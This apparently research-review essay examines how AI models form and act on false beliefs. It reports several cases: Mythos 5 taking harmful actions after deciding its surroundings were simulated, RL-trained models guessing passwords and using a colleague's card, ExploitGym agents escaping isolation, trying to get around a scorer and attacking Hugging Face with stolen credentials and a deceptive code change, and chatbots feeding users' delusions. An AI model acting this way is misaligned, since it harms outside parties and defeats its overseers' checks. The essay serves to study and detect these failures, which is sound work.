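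One interpretation is that the model will cause severe harm only if it believes nobody real will suffer, which fits an honest mistake. But it is suspicious that whenever the model accepted that the infrastructure was real, it found a different reason to think nobody would be harmed. The experiment can't settle this because the environment really was simulated and a program played the people, so the model's conclusions were correct.

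### What the models admitted when asked

When questioned, Mythos 5 sometimes admitted that there was some chance of real harm. When Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew its admission in 56 percent of cases and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

Anthropic concludes that at least one of the two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This doesn't quite follow, because people can give a careless estimate and correct it when challenged. But the model received no new evidence about the internet between the two answers. If anything, a worried question from a human should have made real harm seem slightly more likely. Careless first estimates should also err in both directions, whereas Mythos 5 was eight times as likely to withdraw the admission as to act on it. This favors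 motivated reasoning over an honest mistake.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read. It did so in 27 percent of these answers, compared with 13 percent of answers to an ordinary question. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back its concerns when communicating with people. But the model may instead have learned that private notes tend to contain doubts and confessions, and so include more of them when asked for such a note. In that case neither figure measures a hidden belief. The result is evidence that the model's answers don't simply report a fixed opinion, but it doesn't show which answer, if either, reflects what the model believes.

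Two other signs are weaker still. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers immediately after dangerous actions and in 17 percent after harmless ones. We would expect a lower rate after dangerous actions if the model were justifying what it had just done, but the difference is small. Five times, when the model saw signs that its surroundings were real, it remarked that the step it was about to take would succeed either way. That could suggest indifference, but none of the five steps was harmful, and a careful engineer might have made the same remark.

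The research model's answers show how easily an honest mistake can look like hypocrisy. Anthropic asked it whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said that it would not, and in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. This is not a contradiction, because someone who honestly believes that a gun is a stage prop can say that they would never fire a real one and still pull the trigger.

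### Looking for doubt inside the model

A model's internal activity might show what it believes even if its words can't. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic examined these activations with two tools that turn them into words.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which they measure as follows:

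fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The NLAs reach scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. The training checks only whether a description helps with the rebuilding, not whether it is true.

The descriptions capture something the model uses. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, worked out how this would change the activation, and made that change inside the model. About half the time, the new line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

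However, the descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of an NLA description that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Anyone can catch such an error by reading the text, but a claim about what the model privately thinks can't be checked that way.

The other tool, the template lens, is simpler. It takes the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text, then measures how closely a new activation resembles that average. *Template lens* (ec75hash, 2026) describes a version built for the open model Qwen3.6-27B. With 12 words to choose from, it identified the right one up to 98 percent of the time. With 175 words, its accuracy was 31 percent, and it sometimes detected "bluff" when the text was about a cliff. It also couldn't distinguish a model that was talking about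 deception from one that was deceiving someone.

In the Mythos 5 transcript, the template lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar sentences. The sentences themselves contained no such words. The NLA detected a signal that something was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had written about a simulation. In one, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA's description referred to a real one.

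These findings suggest that the text expressed more confidence than the model had, but the evidence is weak because 81 percent of the 234 actions had no such signal. The word "real" is also ambiguous. A description of a "real Stripe Checkout page" might mean that the model had privately concluded it was on the internet, or only that the page had loaded properly and looked like Stripe's.

The NLA also consistently produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" in 103 (4 percent) of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated and its actions harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the NLA may only have been describing the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing. The researchers checked answers in which the research model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable signal of this kind. That comparison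 doesn't rule out the innocent explanation, because those answers contained no argument for continuing. A better comparison would be with answers in which a model correctly argues that it is in a simulation.

Anthropic calls the interpretability results inconclusive on their own, because NLAs can invent things and single-word scores are hard to interpret, but gives them some weight because they agree with the results of its questioning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly to check the readings. Researchers can only test whether the readings vary as they should. For instance, NLA readings showed signs of Claude suspecting a test on 26 percent of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations.

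### What the models learned in training

Anthropic also searched its reinforcement learning records for the origin of the problem. A classifier looked for episodes in which a model recognized a rule, argued its way to a convenient conclusion, and then broke the rule. It flagged about 2 to 4 percent of episodes across five models. In 42 percent of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the largest group, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. The model used the excuse that the situation wasn't real in only 0.5 percent.

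A separate search for reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model excused as simulated found them in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000. Most came from a group of tasks in which the model operated mock websites and applications. Some of those tasks had a flaw that made the intended solution impossible, and the model then guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other users' accounts or invented data. Once, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

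The model was right that it was in a sandbox with mock-up websites, and no colleague lost any money. This supports the honest-mistake reading, because a model that encounters only fake websites when it is in trouble can't learn what a real one looks like in the same circumstances. But even a correct belief that a website is fake doesn't make it acceptable to use somebody else's card. The model had come to treat rules as less important in simulated surroundings, which became dangerous once it wrongly believed its surroundings were simulated.

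It is unclear how much this explains. Within this group of tasks, the excuse fell from 0.65 percent of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14 percent late in it, when it should have become more common if training had rewarded it. The late figure was still higher than for most other recent models. Anthropic also thinks Mythos 5 behaved worse because the company left out some training meant to teach the model when to give up.

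Howe and Carroll show that reinforcement learning can produce motivated reasoning even in a small model. They trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B to prefer particular choices, such as a safe option over a risky one, or an immediate reward over a larger, later one. They trained another copy to comply with harmful requests. They then gave each model written principles that called for the opposite behavior. As training progressed, the models increasingly reinterpreted the principles instead of following them. One model's reasoning was that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and leading them to fight racism.

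The clearest evidence comes from the choices between safe and risky options. One copy of the model was trained to be cautious and another to take risks, and each argued for the option its training favored when its principles favored the other. Both copies reasoned about the same choices, so their training must have determined which side they argued for. To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had a Gemini model rate the reasoning from 1 to 5, and its ratings were within one point of a human's in 46 of 50 cases.

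The main experiment made motivated reasoning more likely by asking the model for its preferred answer before it considered the principles. When the researchers removed that request, motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, but less steadily. The study shows that a trained preference can shape a model's arguments, but not that this happened to Mythos 5. That model had no known preference for attacking strangers, although training may well have given it a strong preference for completing tasks.

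### Patients who don't act on their delusions

Psychiatrists have long known patients whose words and actions conflict. Eugen Bleuler called this double bookkeeping in 1911. He observed that patients who thought they were kings, emperors or popes mostly did ordinary work. *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum* describes a man who said the nurses were trying to poison him but gladly ate the food they served.

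Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas (2023) interviewed 25 patients for *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder*, and 24 described living in two realities. One was the world they shared with other people, and the other was private and contained any voices or delusions. Eighteen felt that the private reality gave them access to a deeper truth. During calmer periods most could keep the two apart, and they usually didn't act on their psychotic experiences. During acute episodes they confused the two.

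Mythos 5 also kept two accounts of its situation, but it acted on the false one. It sometimes admitted the truth but still behaved as though the internet was simulated. The man in the hospital, by contrast, states a false belief but behaves as though the food is safe, which it is. In acting on its false account, Mythos 5 more closely resembles people with delusional disorder, who are more likely than people with schizophrenia to act on their delusions. But according to *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, they are also more likely to look for proof, which Mythos 5 never did systematically.

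If the drive to finish the task distorted the model's reasoning, self-deception may be a better comparison than delusion. Lancellotta and Bortolotti (2019) explain in *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* that self-deceived people believe what they want to be true, such as that they failed an exam because they were tired. Delusions may also involve such motives, but many are about things nobody would want to be true. The two aren't sharply distinct, since even a belief in persecutors can protect someone's self-esteem by giving them others to blame.

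### Is "belief" the right word?

Double bookkeeping has led some philosophers to deny that delusions are beliefs. Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, set out two arguments for this view. One is that delusions, unlike beliefs, don't respond to evidence, and the other is that they don't guide action. Greg Currie, who thinks delusions are closer to imaginings, is one of several philosophers who would reserve the word "belief" for states that respond to evidence and guide action.

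Bortolotti and Miyazono reply that many ordinary beliefs would fail these tests. Prejudices survive contrary evidence, and hypocrites don't act on what they sincerely claim to believe. Schizophrenia also reduces motivation, so a patient may have a genuine belief and still do nothing about it. They add that attributing a delusion to someone, like attributing a belief, often helps others predict and understand what that person does.

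By these standards, Mythos 5's claim about the simulation was more like a belief than some delusions are. The model acted in line with it, and gave up its plan when a tool's output explicitly identified the host as real. The admissions of risk were much less like beliefs, since they changed easily and had almost no effect on what the model did. Low motivation can't explain that lack of effect, because Mythos 5 worked on its plan for more than 1,800 actions.

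The comparison does not hold for stability, because Mythos 5's conviction depended on its context. It therefore seems reasonable to say that Mythos 5 believed in the simulation within that context, without assuming that it has a general opinion about it.

Currie's distinction between believing and imagining may be testable in a model. In Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers showed a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. The word "python" became much more prominent among the concepts the model was ready to put into words. But a separate measure of how the model represented the code itself hardly changed, although it changed a great deal when the code really was Python. A similar measure for real and simulated systems could show whether Mythos 5 represented its targets as simulated or only wrote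 as if they were.

That still wouldn't separate an honest mistake from motivated reasoning, because both end in a belief that the model actually holds. Researchers would need to keep the evidence the same and change what the model gains from its conclusion. Offering the research model a way to quit without penalty did this, but Anthropic reports only how often the model quit, not what it concluded about the internet. If models that could quit were more likely to recognize that the internet was real, that would be good evidence that the pressure to finish had distorted their judgment.

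## How do several agents, or a model and a user, come to share a false belief?

Mythos 5 reached its conclusion about the internet on its own. When several agents can read one another's text, they can also make a false claim look better supported by repeating it. Suppose one agent guesses that a server is offline and writes this in a shared file. A second agent reads the file and repeats the claim in a summary. A third agent then finds two reports that the server is offline, although nobody has checked. If it treats them as independent, it counts one guess twice.

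### What a repeated report is worth

A second report from the same source can add some evidence, because two agents may read the same document and make different mistakes, but it adds less than an independent report would. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how well models allow for this. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, each of which produced three reports. Each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. The researchers varied how closely the reports from one source were correlated, told the models the exact figures, and compared the models' answers on 2,976 problems with the answers Bayes' rule gives.

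The table covers three matching reports from one source, with even odds before the first report. The last column is approximate because the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, didn't follow a fixed rule.

| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Justified confidence | Confidence implied by Haiku's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 84% |
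| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 79% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 65% | 86% |

Haiku gave three copies of one report almost as much weight as three independent reports. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, matched Bayes' rule almost exactly. An instruction to count each source only once improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies. When the reports were independent, it made all three models' answers worse, and the two stronger models ignored good evidence because they followed it faithfully.

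Capable models can therefore avoid double counting if someone tells them which reports share a source. Agents usually have to work this out from messages that don't say where a claim came from. In one experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed. Their acceptance of a rumor stayed above 50 percent both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge reviewed the matter, even though the judge could read the original material.

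### A check that didn't exist

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

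Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the specified flaw didn't lead to the flag. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking in. Another agent later retrieved the real flag from its own target and confirmed that the method worked. OpenAI did not check transcripts for use of the specified flaw, so the agents could then have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead they kept looking for a better method, because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used that flaw.

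The theory was reasonable at first. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and said that other approaches would fail. The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and took it to mean that the scorer would check how they got the flag. Like Mythos 5, they started with a false belief that their developer had given them some reason to hold.

About ten hours after the board began, its founder passed its work to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder told the new agent that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning it would check how an agent got its flag. This was an inference from a paper, but the founder stated it as fact. The new agent became an important organizer and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

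The agents could also have arrived at the theory without the board. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, with similar instructions and access to the same paper. Even if many had reached the same conclusion separately, their agreement would have added little evidence, because copies of one model may share a misreading. The founder made a related mistake when other agents started to post on the board. It concluded that many of them had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realizing that its own messages had prompted them.

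From the evening of July 9 until the attack on July 11, most of the board's activity was aimed at getting around the imagined check. Agents tried to alter the test programs, the records of what they had done, and the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these attempts, since the agents were looking for clues there about how the scorer worked. An automated review of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, although 89 also sought task solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

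The false theory helps explain why the agents thought Hugging Face was worth attacking, but not why they were willing to attack it. Agents often recognized that the company was outside the scope of their task, but ethical concerns rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue the attack because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too.

### Why the agents dropped other theories

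The same agents gave up other false theories quite quickly. Their machines sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, and an early theory was that they lacked memory. It lost support when agents reported resets on machines with plenty of free memory. One agent predicted when the next wave of resets would come, and others rejected its theory when the prediction failed. Some agents thought Hugging Face might host the ExploitGym test programs, but the organizer seems to have lost interest after a search found no connection.

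The scorer theory was much harder to test, because the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work, and submitting ended the agent's run. An agent that passed with a computed flag had no ordinary way to tell the others. Agents tried to solve this by leaving behind small programs to report on the scorer after their runs ended. One program revealed the first part of the command used to start the scorer. The organizer also hoped to learn whether an agent had passed, which could have exposed the mistake, but the investigators describe no such result.

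The theory also discouraged agents from testing it. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its computed flag, because they thought the scorer would find the flag in its transcript. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Avoidance may preserve delusions in a similar way. Poisoned agents thought they had little to lose, so some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs. When others urged one agent to end its run for an experiment, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," although it still had a very large budget and could probably have passed by submitting the computed flag.

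The scorer theory was in one respect less like a delusion than Mythos 5's simulation was, because Mythos 5 explained away a great deal of contrary evidence and these agents had almost none. Their mistake was to build days of work on an untested assumption. An agent near the end of its budget could have tested it by submitting a computed flag and trying to report the result.

### When the analyst adopts the agents' view

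The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it by hand.

According to Wijk and colleagues, these analysts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem. It argued that the other agents on the board had approved the change and that, as far as the agent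 knew, the code's owner might have too.

The second analyst provided little independent confirmation, because both analysts were the same model, describing behavior that the agents had already justified to one another. Wijk and colleagues worry that the examples they received make the agents look more honest, or better coordinated, than they were. They saw no specific sign that the analysts lied, but they couldn't rule it out. The review of motives came from the same kind of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to inspect it closely, so the figure of 97 out of 100 is less reliable than the message counts.

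### Stable agreement on an error

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, offers a mathematical model of how false claims spread. Several agents answer the same question over a number of rounds. In each round, an agent's context contains what its neighbors wrote in the previous one. The chance that it adopts a neighbor's claim is:

chance of adoption = σ(a × neighbor's confidence − b × disagreement + c × neighbor's influence)

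The function σ turns any number into a probability, and a, b and c set how much each factor matters. Disagreement is how much the two agents' answers differ in meaning, and influence depends on the neighbor's position in the network.

The formula doesn't account for whether a claim is true, so a false claim spreads as easily as a true one if its author is equally confident. Adopting claims can also make further adoption more likely, because agents disagree less once they have adopted some of each other's claims. For example, if a and b are both 2, the neighbor's confidence is 0.9, and influence plays no part, the chance of adoption rises from 69 to 83 percent when disagreement falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

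Jamshidi also measures how much each agent's answer changes from one round to the next. When the changes approach zero, the group has reached a stable view. This is easy to mistake for a successful discussion, but a group that has settled on an error scores as well on this measure as one that has settled on the truth.

In tests with six agents, five rounds and 1,317 factual questions, false claims had a reproduction number of 1.08. In epidemiology, this is the average number of new cases that each case of a disease causes, and the spread sustains itself when it is above 1. A defense that checked claims against outside information and limited the influence of unreliable agents reduced the number to 0.81. If each round is one generation, 100 adoptions of false claims would lead to about 147 in the fifth generation without the defense and about 35 with it. False claims spread more in networks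 where a few agents had most of the connections, with a reproduction number of 1.21.

Agents may also be more inclined than people to follow a crowd. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had large groups of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see each song's recommendation count, popular songs pulled far ahead, and the results depended less and less on the songs' own appeal. The agents were generally much more susceptible to this than people in a similar experiment, and their runaway choices were less likely to correct themselves. A song recommendation can't be false, though, so the experiment shows herding and not the spread of errors.

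### When a delusion fills the context

A chatbot and its user can also develop a false belief together. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who had gone through this. In every case the chatbot had claimed romantic love or a strong friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested how the length of such a conversation affects a model. One researcher held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had a name and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality.

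The researchers then tested five other models on new messages from Lee, such as one in which he proposed to stop his psychiatric medication. The models saw either none of the earlier conversation, the first 50 turns, or all of it, with the chatbot's turns presented as their own. People rated 195 responses from 0 to 3 for risky behavior, such as confirming the delusion or adding to it, and for safe behavior, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

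| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change, as risk was already 1.65 without it |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns, then leveled off |

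A long delusional conversation therefore made two models more dangerous and two others safer. Claude and GPT-5.2 treated the conversation as evidence about Lee's health. GPT-5.2 quoted his remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of, and told him this was a warning sign. Claude apologized for having helped to build the delusion, although another model had written those replies. So a model can disown words that appear to be its own, whereas Gemma tended to stand by its visible first answers. But in one reply to the full conversation, Claude tried to talk Lee out of recruiting followers and still assured him that the log they had kept of the simulation was real.

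Gemini's failures didn't come from a lack of knowledge. It advised Lee to stay on his medication, but only because this would protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. When the researchers revealed the test, it wrote, "I actively participated in, reinforced, and systematized the delusions." Mythos 5 also judged evidence much better outside the situation in which it had gone wrong. Gemini, however, still had the whole conversation in its context when it described its mistakes, so a change in what the researchers asked was enough to get an accurate assessment.

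The results come from a single conversation and mostly from one response to each message. Later turns were also more extreme than earlier ones, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of content. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

### How an agreeable chatbot can mislead a careful user

In Nicholls and colleagues' study, the models did more harm by accepting Lee's beliefs as the starting point for their replies than by flattering Lee. Flattery did not consistently accompany the risky behavior. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this acceptance, a kind of sycophancy in which a chatbot supports whatever opinion the user has just expressed.

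The user starts at even odds on a claim and updates by Bayes' rule. In each round, the user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. The chatbot then draws two facts, each of which has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to invent it. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial, so each reported fact multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The user becomes 99 percent sure of the false view once the chatbot has reported twelve more facts for it than for the true one.

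Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99 percent sure of the false view. This happened significantly more often when only 10 percent of replies were sycophantic, and in half of conversations when every reply was. Users treat the chatbot's repetition of their own opinion as evidence for it. Circular inference similarly counts a repeated belief as new evidence.

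Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the effect but didn't remove it. If the user voices the false view, at least one of the two facts will support it in 64 percent of rounds (1 − 0.6²). A sycophantic chatbot can report a supporting fact in all of those rounds, whereas an impartial one would report a supporting fact in only 40 percent of all rounds.

The researchers also simulated users who know that chatbots may be sycophantic and estimate how often this one is. These users came to hold false beliefs much less often. When 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, they still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth misled these users more than one that made things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

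The paper's title is a little stronger than these results. The first kind of user is "ideal" only in following Bayes' rule, since they have a false belief about the chatbot. The informed user is a fairer test. If their expectations about chatbots are accurate, they must be right at least 99 percent of the time when they are 99 percent sure. So if they start from even odds, they can become that sure of a false claim in at most about 1 percent of conversations, averaged over the chatbots they might meet. With a billion users, that could still be a very large number of people.

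Real users don't always become skeptical when they should. Through conversations with chatbots, Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. In the simulations, strong suspicion makes a user discount what the chatbot says, so the simulations leave out something that kept these two men listening. One possibility is the affection that chatbots expressed in every one of the real chat logs.

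## Which signals show that reasoning has lost touch with the facts?

Torres and Brooks already held false beliefs by the time they suspected their chatbots of sycophancy. An automatic detector might catch the problem sooner. Some detectors compare a model's answers, some also examine its chain of thought, and others measure its internal activity. The evidence can also be given to a second reader who hasn't seen what came before it.

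A detector usually scores how suspicious each answer is. Researchers grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect detector 100 percent. AUROC only measures how well a detector ranks answers, so anyone using the detector must still decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. The Martingale Score can't be used as a detector in this way, because it measures a tendency across many questions and can't single out an individual chain of reasoning.

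### Disagreement among answers

Asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model may sometimes give the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this kind of inconsistency as a warning. Their method samples several answers to the same question, usually ten, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The spread across the groups is the semantic entropy. In its simplest form, where p is the share of answers in a group, it is:

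semantic entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten mean the same | 0 |
| Six say G12C and four say G12D | 0.67 |
| All ten mean different things | 2.30 |

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79 percent, compared with 69 percent for ordinary entropy, which also rises when a model merely varies its wording. Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong, however. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

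Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then gave new answers to those questions. If these answers disagreed with the claim or with one another, the claim was suspect.

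Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Ten identical answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit the method to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Gemini's error about the year seems to be consistent rather than arbitrary. Larger models may make more consistent errors, since Llama 3.3 70B repeated its wrong answers more consistently than the smaller Llama did.

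For a long chain of reasoning, semantic entropy also depends on where the sampling starts. When Anthropic replayed the research model's deliberation about the internet, the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75 percent of replays. If all the other replays reached the opposite conclusion, the semantic entropy would be 0.56, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups, and a detector would have measured considerable uncertainty. But after the original deliberation, the model nearly always said that its targets weren't real. Samples taken from that point would mostly agree, because they would all have the false conclusion in their context.

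A detector for drift should therefore resample from a point before the false claim first appeared, which is hard to find without knowing which claim is false. Resampling would also take a lot of compute. The research model's deliberation took about 50,000 tokens, so ten replays would need about half a million.

### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

Several chains of thought can reach the same answer for incompatible reasons. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of a model's four answers mentioned New York City, but the reasoning behind them differed and included unsupported claims. The paper's detector, RACE, looks for such differences. The model answers a question once, then five more times for comparison. A small language model condenses each chain of thought to the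 steps that lead to its answer, and RACE adds up four scores. The table shows how well each score worked alone for five reasoning models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

| Score | What makes an answer suspicious | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of reasoning | The other chains contradict steps in the main one | 75–80% |
| Uncertainty of answers | The sampled answers differ in meaning | 74–78% |
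| Fit | The main chain is a poor predictor of the sampled answers | 67–69% |
| Speculation | The full chain names many things that the condensed one leaves out | 51–57% |
| All four together | | 78–81% |

Most of RACE's advantage over semantic entropy apparently came from making better use of the information in the answers. On the same questions and models, semantic entropy reached only 52 to 56 percent, while SINdex, the existing method RACE uses to score answer uncertainty, reached 74 to 78 percent from the answers alone. Including the chains of thought added another 3 or 4 points. RACE didn't always score higher, though. With one of these models, QwQ-32B, on a different set of questions, it scored 77 percent and semantic entropy scored 80.

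The speculation score did little better than guessing, so wandering reasoning is a weak warning sign. A check of fit might be more useful for unusual failures. It might have caught the error when the Qwen model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar and then answered 0.

RACE can't detect a false premise that all the chains share if they reason from it in the same way. Mythos 5's chain of thought would probably have passed the check of fit easily, because publishing the malicious package was a sensible next step if the internet was a simulation built for the exercise.

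### Why reasoning makes some errors harder to spot

A chain of thought often prevents mistakes, but it can make the remaining ones look more convincing. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions with and without step-by-step reasoning, then used the probability of the chosen option to predict whether it was wrong.

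| Model and test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC without reasoning | AUROC with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 90.5% | 97.7% | 86.0% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 90.2% | 95.0% | 79.8% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic subjects | 80.8% | 91.6% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, science | 67.4% | 87.9% | 78.2% | 70.2% |

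In every case, accuracy rose and the detector got worse. Part of the detector's decline could be a selection effect. If reasoning corrects the mistakes a model made with low confidence, the remaining mistakes will be the ones it made with high confidence from the start, which were always hard to detect.

Selection doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. Cheng and colleagues looked at the science questions that the DeepSeek model got wrong after reasoning. Without reasoning, the model had tended to give its answers to these questions a lower probability, but with reasoning it gave its wrong answers about as high a probability as its answers in general. We would expect this if the model treats its own steps as evidence.

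Fewer mistakes also mean that a larger share of alarms are false, even if the detector stays equally good. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones. Without reasoning, Llama makes 95 mistakes in 1,000 answers to science questions. The detector flags 76 of them along with 181 right answers, so 30 percent of its alarms are real. With reasoning, Llama makes only 23 mistakes. The detector flags about 18 of those and 195 right answers, so 9 percent of its alarms are real. The user is still better off with the reasoning model, since about 5 mistakes get past the detector instead of 19. But people who check about 12 alarms to find one mistake may stop checking.

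Cheng and colleagues also tested other detectors on tasks with longer answers. Reasoning weakened detectors that measure internal activity, or ask the model how sure it is, more than those that compare several answers. Some of the more sophisticated methods no longer outperformed perplexity, a simple measure based on the probability the model assigns to its own text.

### Following an error through a model's internal activity

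A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the sentence the model just wrote is false. Because mistakes build on one another in a long chain of reasoning, *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses two probes. One estimates whether the latest sentence introduces a false or unsupported claim, and the other estimates whether the reasoning as a whole now rests on such claims. Both produce a new score after every sentence, so an alarm could interrupt the model before it finishes.

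The researchers represent each sentence by a weighted average of its activations. Later tokens get more weight, up to about 2.7 times that of the first token, because they are computed from the earlier ones and so carry more information about the whole sentence. The researchers leave out earlier sentences because an average over everything written so far would hardly change when a new sentence arrived, which would make a new mistake hard to notice.

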